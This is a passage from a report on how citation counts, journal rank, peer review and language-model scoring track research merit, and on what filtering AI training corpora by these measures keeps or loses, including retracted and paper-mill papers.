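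How common delayed recognition seems depends on the definition. Ke and colleagues call it "not exceptional" because their scale has no natural cut-off. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* reports that Glänzel and Garfield found 1.3 cases in every 10,000 papers when they counted only those neglected at first and highly cited later. At that rate, a pool of a million papers would contain 130 of them, some of which would be among the most important works in the pool.

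### Novel work and slow early citation

A bias against novelty would affect many more papers. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to journals further apart in subject. Their summary of the work reports that only 11% of about a million articles published in 2001 made any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

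Highly novel papers were less likely than comparable ordinary papers to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. After 14 years, their odds of being in the top 1% of their field were 40% higher. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (average citations per recent article) 18% lower than those of journals that published similar but conventional work.

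This is good evidence that early citations and journal rank undervalue a particular kind of paper. The delay matters most for recent work, since 25 years of citations are now available for a paper from 2001. But a paper's journal never changes, so ranking by journal would make the bias permanent.

The advantage is also small in absolute terms. Odds 40% higher than about 1% are about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel papers failed to become big hits. Many of them may have been unsuccessful experiments. Wang and colleagues describe novel research as high-risk and found that its citation counts varied 15% more.

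The measure also misses much unfashionable work. A philosophy paper that revives a neglected argument but cites only the usual journals would not count as novel, nor would a history paper on a topic that went out of style in the 1970s. The finding applies to papers that combine distant literatures, and Wang and colleagues found that the extra recognition came mainly from outside the home field.

### How far reviewers agree

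Reviewers can judge a paper before anyone has cited it, but they often disagree with each other. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* cites several studies that found low agreement, though the title of *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports the opposite for a German medical journal.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether its review committees agree. In 2014 its organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on a quarter of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions and got similar results, with each committee rejecting about half of the papers that the other accepted.

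If two committees each accept a quarter of the submissions and half of their choices match, the normal model behind Taylor and Russell's tables implies a correlation of about 0.53 between their judgements. If their errors are independent, each committee's judgement correlates about 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with merit, and each accepts about 62% of the best quarter of papers. That percentage is lower if the committees share a taste for certain topics.

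Reviews and citations agree even less with each other. Hoepner and colleagues compared average review scores with the logarithm of citations per month for 15,002 accepted papers from many conferences and workshops. The correlation was 0.19 overall. It was 0.15 at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and between 0.09 and 0.10 at NeurIPS in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

These figures understate the relationship because they exclude rejected papers and so cover only a narrow range of scores. If NeurIPS accepted the top quarter strictly by score, a correlation of 0.09 among accepted papers would correspond to about 0.18 among all submissions. The same adjustment raises ICLR's figure to about 0.29.

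These numbers allow a rough estimate of how well citations track merit in machine learning. If review scores correlate 0.73 with merit and the errors in the two measures are unrelated, citations would correlate about 0.25 with merit at NeurIPS and 0.4 at ICLR. Selecting the top tenth of papers by citations would then capture only 19 to 27% of the top tenth by merit. The calculation assumes a lot. If reviewers and citing authors both favour famous authors or popular topics, citations are an even weaker guide to merit.

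Averaging reviewers' scores may also penalise work that divides opinion. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed 456 manuscripts that a social simulation journal rejected. Among those eventually published, papers that had caused more disagreement among reviewers tended to receive more citations. This is a small study of one journal, but it suggests that some experts can admire a paper whose average score is middling.

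### What journals reject

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and other journals published 757 of the rest. Each of the 14 most-cited papers had been rejected by at least one of the three journals, and editors had rejected 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

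The journals rejected nearly everything, so their missing all 14 of the most-cited papers is weak evidence that they were biased against such papers. If they had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 that eventually appeared somewhere, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Editors rejected 77% of all the manuscripts without review at least once, and they also reject good studies that fall outside a journal's subject. The result does show that the journals had little ability to spot the most-cited papers in advance. Below the very top, papers with better reviews generally went on to receive more citations.

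A larger study in ecology is more favourable to journals. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed authors about the history of 10,580 published papers. They counted a paper as high-impact if it was in the top tenth for citations in the journal that finally published it. Editors were only 23% as likely to reject these papers without review as they were to reject ordinary papers, and 41% as likely to reject them after review. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that rejected them.

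That 3.8% probably understates the mistakes. Most rejected papers moved to journals with lower impact factors, where they may have attracted fewer citations for that reason alone. Papers that moved to a journal with a similar impact factor offer a fairer comparison. They received 16% fewer citations than the median paper in the same journal that had never been rejected. Rejection therefore predicts later citations, but only modestly. The survey also couldn't include papers that were never published, and only 24% of contacted authors replied.

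Reviewers can favour new findings and still resist unfamiliar approaches. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* describes a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred to publish new findings, and a study of 100 leading journals in which 1% of published studies were replications (repeats of earlier research). Neither a careful replication nor an unusual theoretical essay would satisfy a reviewer who wants a surprising result from a familiar method.

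### Highly cited findings that failed to replicate

Replication is a check on merit that doesn't depend on citations. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the papers had replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The half that did not replicate had received an average of 153 more citations each.

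Experts were better at judging which findings to trust. Before the replications, researchers in the field bet on the results, and their bets predicted the outcomes well. Papers the bettors doubted tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. If so, the negative correlation between citations and reliability could result from collider bias, and might not exist among all the papers researchers write.

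Other work casts doubt on a general negative relationship between citations and replicability. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy themselves mention an analysis of a wider set of projects in which papers with clearer replications had slightly more citations. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes from its own analysis and from expert judgement that citations do not predict replicability in either direction. If so, a filter based on citations would let through failed findings about as often as sound ones.

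Citing authors are slow to react when a finding fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked a sample of later papers that cited the failed studies, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. They also found no significant change in the citation gap after the replications appeared. However, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers and found that a published failure was associated with an average decline of 14% in citations over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's smaller study had only a few years of data after the replications and could easily have missed a decline of that size. But a paper that keeps 86% of its expected citations would still pass almost any citation threshold it had passed before.

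The most recent large project suggests that weak findings are common in reviewed journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. On average, the new studies were large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of judging replication, with a median of 49.3%, so a paper that fails one test may pass another. Some decline was to be expected because the team chose only positive results, which chance tends to inflate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the wider effort involved 865 researchers and also examined whether people and machines could predict which findings would replicate.

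Clinical research has fewer direct tests of its most cited work. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found 89 highly cited studies that met its criteria, but only 24 had a suitable replication. A high citation count therefore doesn't show that another team has confirmed the result.

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that an invalid paper matters little if everyone ignores it, but can misdirect years of research if the field accepts it. Its example is the mistaken belief that stress causes ulcers. Filtering training text by citations removes the harmless errors and keeps the influential ones.

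### Strong work that nobody rediscovers

Most of the evidence on overlooked work uses later citations to decide which papers deserved attention. This is circular, because a strong paper that nobody ever rediscovers looks the same as a weak one. Ke and colleagues had records of 35.2 million Web of Science papers but analysed only the 22.4 million with at least one citation. The other 12.8 million (36%) could not, by definition, be sleeping beauties, the term for papers recognised long after publication.

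Filippo Radicchi, who co-wrote the study, told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years would probably never have any. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, which examines papers that did wake, similarly reports that the chance of waking after a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. This would happen if most neglected papers were weak, but also if good papers became harder to find as the people who remembered them retired.

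The number of rediscovered papers is therefore only a lower limit on the number of strong papers that were neglected. If people eventually rediscover every such paper, Glänzel and Garfield's figure of 1.3 in 10,000 papers is the true one. If they rediscover one in ten, the true figure is 13 in 10,000, and if they rediscover one in 100, it is 130 in 10,000. We can't use citation data to determine which rate is right.

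New tests of language models can have the same circularity, so a model that recognised the merit of an obscure paper could lose marks for it. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers scores, described as gold-standard, for the scientific value of papers, partly so that automated research systems can rank ideas. Citations make up 29.5% of each score and journal prestige 15.3%. The researchers weighted the other components, such as novelty and breadth of references, by how well they helped to predict citations and journal prestige. One of these, the number of authors and countries, makes up 10.1% of the score, which puts a philosopher who writes alone at a disadvantage. For five of the six disciplines, the researchers also gathered candidate papers in descending order of citations.

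To test whether citations and peer review identify strong work without reasoning in a circle, someone has to read and judge a sample of uncited and rejected papers without knowing their history. Replication provides a similar check on experiments, but so far researchers have mostly replicated papers that already had some prominence.

### How the case differs by field

The clearest examples of important papers that had few citations for decades come from physics, chemistry and statistics. Subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics also lead Ke and colleagues' list of disciplines with the most extreme cases. But the list ranks disciplines by their share of the top cases, so a discipline can rank high just because it is large. Ke and colleagues also warn that citation habits make fields hard to compare. The evidence that novel work is cited slowly at first covers all the sciences, and is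 the best support for a systematic bias rather than a few famous accidents.

In medicine, the study of three leading journals shows that editors can't reliably pick out future successes, but it doesn't show that they reject unfashionable work in particular. Some medical papers do gain recognition late. *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found that many of these "sleeping beauties" that were cited by patents ended up among the 10 to 20% most cited papers in their field. In ecology, the survey evidence suggests that journals make fairly few serious mistakes, at least as measured by citations. The best evidence of inconsistent reviewing comes from machine learning, and such inconsistency would lead to strong papers of every kind being rejected.

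In psychology and economics, there is much stronger evidence that weak work is accepted than that strong work is overlooked. Replication projects have tested prominent papers and found that many fail to replicate, but they have not looked for sound results among uncited papers. A low citation count is also weak evidence of an individual paper's quality in these fields. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years.

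The humanities have the least evidence, though there are signs of a narrow canon in science and technology studies, a field that draws on history, philosophy and sociology. *Troubling the Canon* examined five decades of the field's journals and found that only one of the most-cited 3% of articles was even partly in a language other than English. That could reflect which journals the researchers chose and which languages readers know, as well as neglect of good work. None of the studies above had experts read neglected papers in philosophy, history or literature, so the case for systematic neglect in those fields rests on how citation works in general and on the likelihood that a good paper has fewer chances to be noticed in a slow, small field.

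## Selecting papers by journal rank, citation count or model score

Journal rank and citation counts are loose guides to merit, but some developers have used them to choose papers for a corpus because databases supply them for millions of papers, too many for developers to read. Other developers now use a language model to score each paper. Experiments have found almost no benefit from choosing papers by journal or citations, though the experiments tested skills that depend little on knowledge of a field. Models that score papers consistently give higher scores to certain topics and phrasings, and some are trained to judge papers from citation counts.

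### Journal rank in Galactica and in a controlled test

Most language models of the early 2020s were trained on huge amounts of web text, but Meta AI trained one for science on a small, selected corpus. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that uncurated text wastes computation on material such as social media conversations and can pass on misinformation. Their corpus had 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from 48 million papers and only 1% from Common Crawl. The papers averaged about 1,800 tokens, so most were probably just abstracts.

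*Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2024) quotes the developers as "excluding papers with a low journal impact factor", along with papers from journals that matched certain keywords.

Galactica did well for its time, scoring 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3. On MATH, a set of difficult math problems, it scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for a Google model with more than four times as many parameters. But Galactica's training differed from the other models' in many ways, so these comparisons can't show whether dropping low-impact journals helped.

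Taylor and colleagues hoped that a model trained on the literature would find "hidden gems" in it. The journal filter makes that harder, because highly novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors. Some journals have no impact factor, and a rule based on impact factors must also cover them. Gao and colleagues' benchmark of research taste gives papers in such journals no points for impact factor, which treats missing data as a sign of low value.

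Laï-king and Paroubek tested selection by journal directly. They took English abstracts totaling about 15.9 billion tokens from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and ranked them by two journal metrics. The first was the journal's h-index, the largest number *h* such that the journal has *h* articles with at least *h* citations each. The second was SJR (Scimago Journal Rank), which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals.

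They then selected abstracts from the top or the middle of each ranking, or at random, and used each selection to further train BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They trained every version for the same number of steps, so a model with a quarter of the abstracts processed each one about four times. The table gives average scores on 11 biomedical language tasks, weighted so that each type of task counts equally. BERT without this extra training scored 75.89.

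| Abstracts selected | 25% of the pool | 50% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.56 | 78.55 |
| Top journals by h-index | 78.25 | 78.64 |
| Middle journals by h-index | 78.59 | 78.53 |
| Top journals by SJR | 78.53 | 78.46 |
| Middle journals by SJR | 78.41 | – |

The best journal-based selection beat the random ones by less than 0.1 points, and the strictest selection by h-index came last. Laï-king and Paroubek made only one random assignment for comparison, so differences this small are probably noise. SJR was also of little use for separating abstracts at the bottom of the ranking, because more than a quarter of the abstracts came from journals with a score of 0.

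The experiment found no gain from filtering by journal, which gives developers a reason not to do it, since filtering can also discard good papers. If journal rank has a correlation of 0.3 with merit, the simple model from the start of the report implies that keeping only the top-ranked half of the pool loses 29% of the best tenth of papers.

### Choosing the most cited papers

Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025) used citation counts in a smaller experiment. For *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, they collected 2,603 health texts to teach software to recognise disinformation by its language. The texts fall into four classes: scientific articles, popular health writing, alternative medicine and disinformation. The researchers at first accepted only scientific articles in the top 10% by citations, because they expected these to be the most rigorous and best written.

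Seidlmayer and colleagues compared choosing highly cited articles with choosing articles at random, regardless of citations. They trained BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, on each set to sort texts into the four classes. With the first 512 tokens of each text as input, its best overall F1 score was 98.2% with the randomly chosen articles and 98.0% with the highly cited ones. They found no significant difference and dropped the citation rule. Dropping it also let them include more texts on topics with few highly cited articles, such as turmeric.

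The task was to distinguish research articles from material in homeopathy journals or on wellness websites. Careful and careless research articles share headings, reference lists and technical vocabulary, so either kind would help teach software what scientific writing looks like. The experiment shows that highly cited articles are no better for this purpose, but it doesn't test whether they are sounder than other articles.

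### Why these tests can't measure lost knowledge

Laï-king and Paroubek's tasks have a similar limitation. In most of them, a model has to mark the names of diseases, chemicals or genes in a passage, or say how two substances in it are related. Because the passage contains the answer, these tasks require familiarity with how biomedical researchers write rather than with what any particular study found, and a model can gain that familiarity from almost any large set of abstracts.

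The extra training did not raise scores even on PubMedQA, one of the question-answering tasks, whose questions are about research abstracts. The original BERT scored 55.24%, slightly higher than every version trained on PubMed. If about 15 billion tokens of biomedical text made no difference to the score, losing a few thousand strong papers would not change it either.

Model size matters too. BERT has about 110 million parameters and can store few details from individual papers, whereas a model a thousand times larger might retain a specific result or argument. A selection rule could therefore make no difference to BERT but remove knowledge that a larger model would have retained. Laï-king and Paroubek also used only abstracts, which leave out most of a paper's reasoning. They suggest repeating the experiment with full text, where each document would have more influence.

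The same objections apply to the possible benefits of filtering. A large model might learn a field better from highly ranked journals, and these experiments would not have detected that either. The experiments show only that a developer can teach a small model biomedical language without considering journal rank.

### A loose filter and a strict filter in one pipeline

Scoring papers with a language model avoids the problem of judging them by their journal. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The pipeline starts with arXiv papers from 2006 to January 2026 and produces two kinds of training data, each with its own filter.

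The larger set is for continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains further on ordinary documents. The team removed duplicates, errata and papers with fewer than three substantial sections, and used a small model to reject clearly defective papers. This left 1.8 million papers, or about 30 billion tokens. The filter sets a low bar for quality, but the section rule could exclude a short mathematical note regardless of how good it is.

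The smaller set is for instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers to teach a model how to respond to users. The team applied stricter rules to this set before scoring any papers. A paper had to have an introduction, at least 1,000 words, and no more than 250 dollar signs per 1,000 words. Formulas in arXiv papers usually have a dollar sign at each end, so a paper with more than about one formula for every eight words would fail.

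A stronger model then gave each remaining paper a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for soundness, novelty, clarity, evidence and writing. The prompt reserved 9 and 10 for rare, particularly strong papers and prohibited adjusting scores for length or topic difficulty. About 356,000 papers scored at least 8.

The team next balanced the subjects, keeping every qualifying paper from the smaller ones and only the highest-scoring papers from the largest. This removed about 138,000 of the papers that the model had rated 8 or higher, or 39%, and left about 218,000. Most of the qualifying papers probably had an 8, since the prompt made higher scores rare. A ranking by score can't separate tied papers, so the choice between two physics papers with an 8 probably depended on something other than their quality. Even after balancing, computer science, physics and mathematics supplied 89% of the papers,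 while economics had only 2,600.

The two filters suit their purposes. Instruction data has to show a model what good answers look like, and 200,000 examples can do that without covering a field, so a false reject does little harm. In continued pretraining, a model could learn what the papers say, and each false reject removes a paper it could have learned from. The strict list would be a poor choice for a corpus meant to represent the best research on arXiv. It is about a fifth the size of the loose one before balancing, and under the simple model, a cut that strict loses much of the strongest work even when scores track merit fairly well.

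Xu and colleagues compare training on papers as plain text with training on the same papers plus a model's reconstruction of how the author might have planned each section, so their experiments don't test either filter against a different selection of papers. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 52.1 on four writing benchmarks after training on the plain papers mixed with web text, and 51.9 without that training. With the reconstructed plans, it averaged between 53.5 and 54.3. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers on language processing, training on the plain papers lowered the score from 39.8 to 35.9. The selected papers therefore did little to improve these skills on their own, and the gains came mostly from the reconstructed plans.

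### What models reward when they rate papers

Even if a developer tells a model to ignore a paper's topic and length, the model's scores may still depend on features that have little to do with soundness. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. The models rated rigour, originality and significance on the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment, and Thelwall averaged five ratings for each article.

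Thelwall then looked for words that were more common in the titles and abstracts of articles scoring above the median than in those scoring below it. From these frequencies it is possible to estimate what would happen if a developer kept only the top half of articles by GPT-OSS-120B's score:

| Word in the title or abstract | Share of those articles kept |
|---|---|
| genome | 76% |
| here | 75% |
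| virus | 73% |
| we | 59% |
| hospital | 30% |
| questionnaire | 25% |
| objectives | 24% |
| students | about 18% |

Some of these words indicate a topic or method, while others reflect writing style. "Here" often comes from the phrase "Here we show", and "objectives" is a common heading in structured abstracts. Journals set some of these conventions, and some journals may publish better work than others, so Thelwall repeated the analysis within each journal. "We" was still associated with higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, and "here" in eight.

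These patterns could reflect real differences in quality, or a model could have learned the same preferences as human experts. Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles. In an earlier study of 122,331 articles from the UK assessment, Thelwall and colleagues found that experts tended to give higher scores to first-person writing and lower scores to qualitative and educational research.

The differences between the models are stronger evidence of bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses, and Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomised trials. At least one of them must be wrong about how these topics compare. Scores also shifted consistently when the models were given full texts instead of titles and abstracts. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored machine learning papers relatively higher when it was given only titles and abstracts.

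Averaging the two models' scores would reduce the errors on which they differ. But "we" and "here" topped both models' lists of favoured words, and "objectives", "materials" and "methods" topped both lists of disfavoured ones, so averaging would leave most of these preferences in place. Thelwall also points out that using one model for every decision could produce stronger overall bias than using a range of experts whose biases differ. This problem applies to a filter that scores millions of papers with one model. If the model scores questionnaire studies low, the filter removes them from the whole corpus, whereas a reviewer who dislikes them rejects only a few.

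*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models for information related to scientific quality. The researchers had two versions of Google's Gemma 2 summarise computer science papers in three sentences each. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell papers in the top quarter by citations from those in the bottom quarter, and did the same for two measures of journal rank.

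The classifier was right 65 to 72% of the time for citations and 73 to 76% for SJR, compared with 50% for guessing. One useful feature responded to literature reviews, which tend to collect more citations. Others responded to the names of popular technologies, such as big data and cloud computing, and some seemed to track academic style.

McCoubrey and colleagues show that the models contain information that predicts citations and journal rank, and that part of it concerns a paper's format, fashionable subject and phrasing. They treat these as features of how models represent quality, but they did not ask the models to rate the papers, so we don't know how far such features affect a rating. The classifier's task was also easier than a real filter's, because they left out the middle half of papers, where most close decisions would fall.

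### Learning to judge papers from citation counts

Developers can also train a model to judge papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick the more cited of two papers. They define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it is expected to receive over time. "Taste" here therefore means skill at predicting citations and at proposing ideas that would attract them.

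They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same arXiv subcategory and a similar date. A pair entered the training data only if the gap in citations was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. In symbols, with *c*<sub>hi</sub> and *c*<sub>lo</sub> for the two counts, the rule is

*c*<sub>hi</sub> − *c*<sub>lo</sub> ≥ 8 and (*c*<sub>hi</sub> − *c*<sub>lo</sub>) / *c*<sub>hi</sub> ≥ 0.3.

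| Citations of the two papers | Gap | Gap as a share of the higher count | Does the pair qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 30 | 75% | Yes |
| 12 and 5 | 7 | 58% | No, the gap is below 8 |
| 100 and 75 | 25 | 25% | No, the share is below 30% |

The rule removes pairs in which a few chance citations could have decided the order, leaving 720,341 pairs. It also means that the preferred paper in every pair has at least 8 citations, so a paper with 7 or fewer can appear in the training data only as the worse of the two, however strong it is.

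Matching by date and subcategory removes two large biases. Without it, a model could learn to prefer older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, or papers from fields with long reference lists. Some topics within a subcategory are still far more popular than others. The arXiv category for quantum physics includes both quantum computing and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and a paper on interpretation could lose to one on computing just because fewer people work on its topic. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse.

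Physics also makes up 83% of the training pairs, while mathematics makes up 4%. Matching keeps each comparison within a field but doesn't give the fields equal weight. Gao and colleagues' benchmark relies on physics even more heavily, since they derived its score weights from 998 quantum physics papers and then applied them to medicine and finance as well.

Training improved Tong and colleagues' best model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7% at picking the more-cited of two papers, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the model scored 83.1%. Because those papers were recent, this test measures how well the model predicts early citations, and highly novel work tends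 to gather citations slowly.

The researchers also tested the model on two sets of more closely matched pairs. In the first, with 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subcategory and quarter of the year. The second had 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model had learned to do more than recognise prestigious research groups and popular subjects. But the training pairs lacked these stricter controls. A famous author's paper could still win there because of its author, and the model would then learn to favour whatever wording and subjects famous authors prefer.

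The same model's accuracy at predicting which of two papers had higher reviewer scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference, also rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. Reviewers read the papers, so this suggests the model learned something related to merit, or at least to reviewers' taste. Its accuracy at predicting which paper had the higher Altmetric score, a measure of online attention, rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. Online attention is a form of visibility, so the model probably learned to predict visibility too.

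The model makes all these judgements from titles, abstracts and dates. In one example, it had to choose between two papers from July 2025, one on a training algorithm and the other on generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, partly because algorithms stay in use longer, while "assuming they are both well-received". That assumption is acceptable for predicting citations, but judging merit requires checking whether the algorithm works.

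Tong and colleagues used the model to train a second one to propose research ideas, but a developer could also use the first as a quality filter. The filter would apply the preferences of citing authors to papers too new to have citations, and it could reject a paper on an unpopular topic before anyone had a chance to cite it. The researchers list delayed recognition as a limitation and suggest modelling how citations change over time. That would help with papers that people eventually rediscover, but strong papers that nobody rediscovers would still count as the worse paper in each pair.

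## Weak and retracted work that passes the filters

Quality classifiers respond to style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in their rewriting test, so a paper with invented data can score as well as an honest one. Publishers usually print corrections as separate documents, so a filter that scores documents one at a time can't connect a paper with the notice that withdrew it. Some rules also remove the corrections. ByteDance's pipeline for arXiv papers drops errata, and K2-V2 requires S2ORC papers to have an abstract, which would probably exclude a three-line retraction notice but keep the retracted paper.

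Few developers try to check facts at this stage. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) acknowledges that its cleaning pipeline for web text doesn't verify facts and may keep misinformation. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes an exception, in which developers trained a small model to score factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and kept documents above the median on all three. The model scores 512 tokens at a time and averages the results, so it might catch a wrong date, but it can't determine whether an experiment took place. The filter would also reject an accurate but dull paper for low engagement.

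### How much the wording of a fraudulent paper reveals

Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, compared 800 papers that journals had retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. A classifier using five features, including jargon and readability, classified 60.7% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier built on document embeddings reached 73.9%. A classifier using single words and pairs of adjacent words did best, at 75.6%, and DataComp-LM's fastText filter uses the same kind of evidence.

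These classifiers were trained on examples of fraud, unlike ordinary quality classifiers. An ordinary classifier might even score the fraudulent papers higher than the genuine ones. The fraudulent papers were easier to read by about a third of a standard deviation, although Markowitz expected them to be harder. If readability is normally distributed, the average fraudulent paper was more readable than about 64% of the genuine ones.

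Even a classifier trained to detect fraudulent papers would remove many genuine ones. One version, which used more than 100 categories of words, caught 75% of the fraudulent papers but also flagged 32% of the genuine ones. In a pool of 10,000 papers of which 100 are fraudulent, it would remove 75 fraudulent papers and about 3,170 genuine ones.

### Paper mills

Paper mills fabricate manuscripts in bulk and sell them to researchers who want more publications. They often work from templates, which makes their papers easier to recognise than individual fraud. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BERT on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. On a separate test set, the model caught 87% of suspected mill papers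 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

The researchers then ran the tool on 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 9.87% of them as resembling paper mill products. In 2022, it flagged nearly 12% of the cancer papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. A developer who selected cancer papers by journal rank would therefore still collect many flagged papers.

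Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the papers their model flagged are genuine. The true figure could be higher, because the genuine papers in their tests came mainly from elite journals and Nordic institutions, and routine papers from elsewhere may look more like mill products. The model flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Differences in where mills find customers probably explain some of that gap. The model also missed Chinese mill papers more often than others, which is evidence against a simple bias toward flagging Chinese work. A developer who dropped every flagged paper would still risk removing sound Chinese research.

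Waiting for journals to retract paper-mill papers would leave most of them in place. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), Richardson summarises a study of organised fraud that he led, published in *PNAS*. The study estimates that journals will retract only about one in four mill papers. It also found that the yearly number of suspected mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold in six years and all papers by about a third. Some of the growth in suspected mill papers may come from people looking harder for them.

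The editors who handle mill papers are not always careful. Richardson and colleagues identified editors who handled problematic articles far more often than chance would explain. They also examined five journals, including one on Egyptian archaeology, in which a broker had promised clients publication. These journals had published more than 20,000 articles, most of them well outside the journals' stated subjects. Publication in a journal is no evidence that anyone reviewed such papers properly.

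### Polished prose after ChatGPT

Good writing used to be weak evidence of good research, partly because both require care. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024 and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used a language model. They measured writing complexity by the length of words and sentences. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024.

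More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference. Promotional language also changed from a good sign to a bad one.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. But reviewers may have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, regardless of the research. The study uses reviewers' decisions as its measure of quality, so it can't separate these explanations. It also can't detect AI help that an author has edited heavily, and it predates today's much stronger models.

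*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that in 2024, 15.8% of retracted papers used at least one of 12 words associated with language models in the title or abstract, compared with 8.1% of all published papers. The paper presents this difference only as a reason for further research, and many honest authors use language models to translate or correct their English.

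Filters will probably accept more weak work as a result. A classifier trained on older text, in which polished writing was usually also careful, would keep scoring polish highly after it became easy to produce. Nobody has yet measured how quality classifiers score AI-polished papers against unpolished ones of equal merit. Scoring polished text lower wouldn't help, since it would penalise careful human writers and researchers who used a model only to fix their grammar.

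### How a nonsense phrase entered papers and models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but the term appears in scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitized two papers from the 1950s read straight across their columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

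The researchers gave language models snippets from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it. The team compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't publish its data in detail.

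By April 2025 the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was in 22 papers. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, reports that investigators treat it as a sign of paper-mill involvement. One journal retracted a paper containing the phrase after finding several other problems. Elsevier first defended its use in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose, and later issued a correction.

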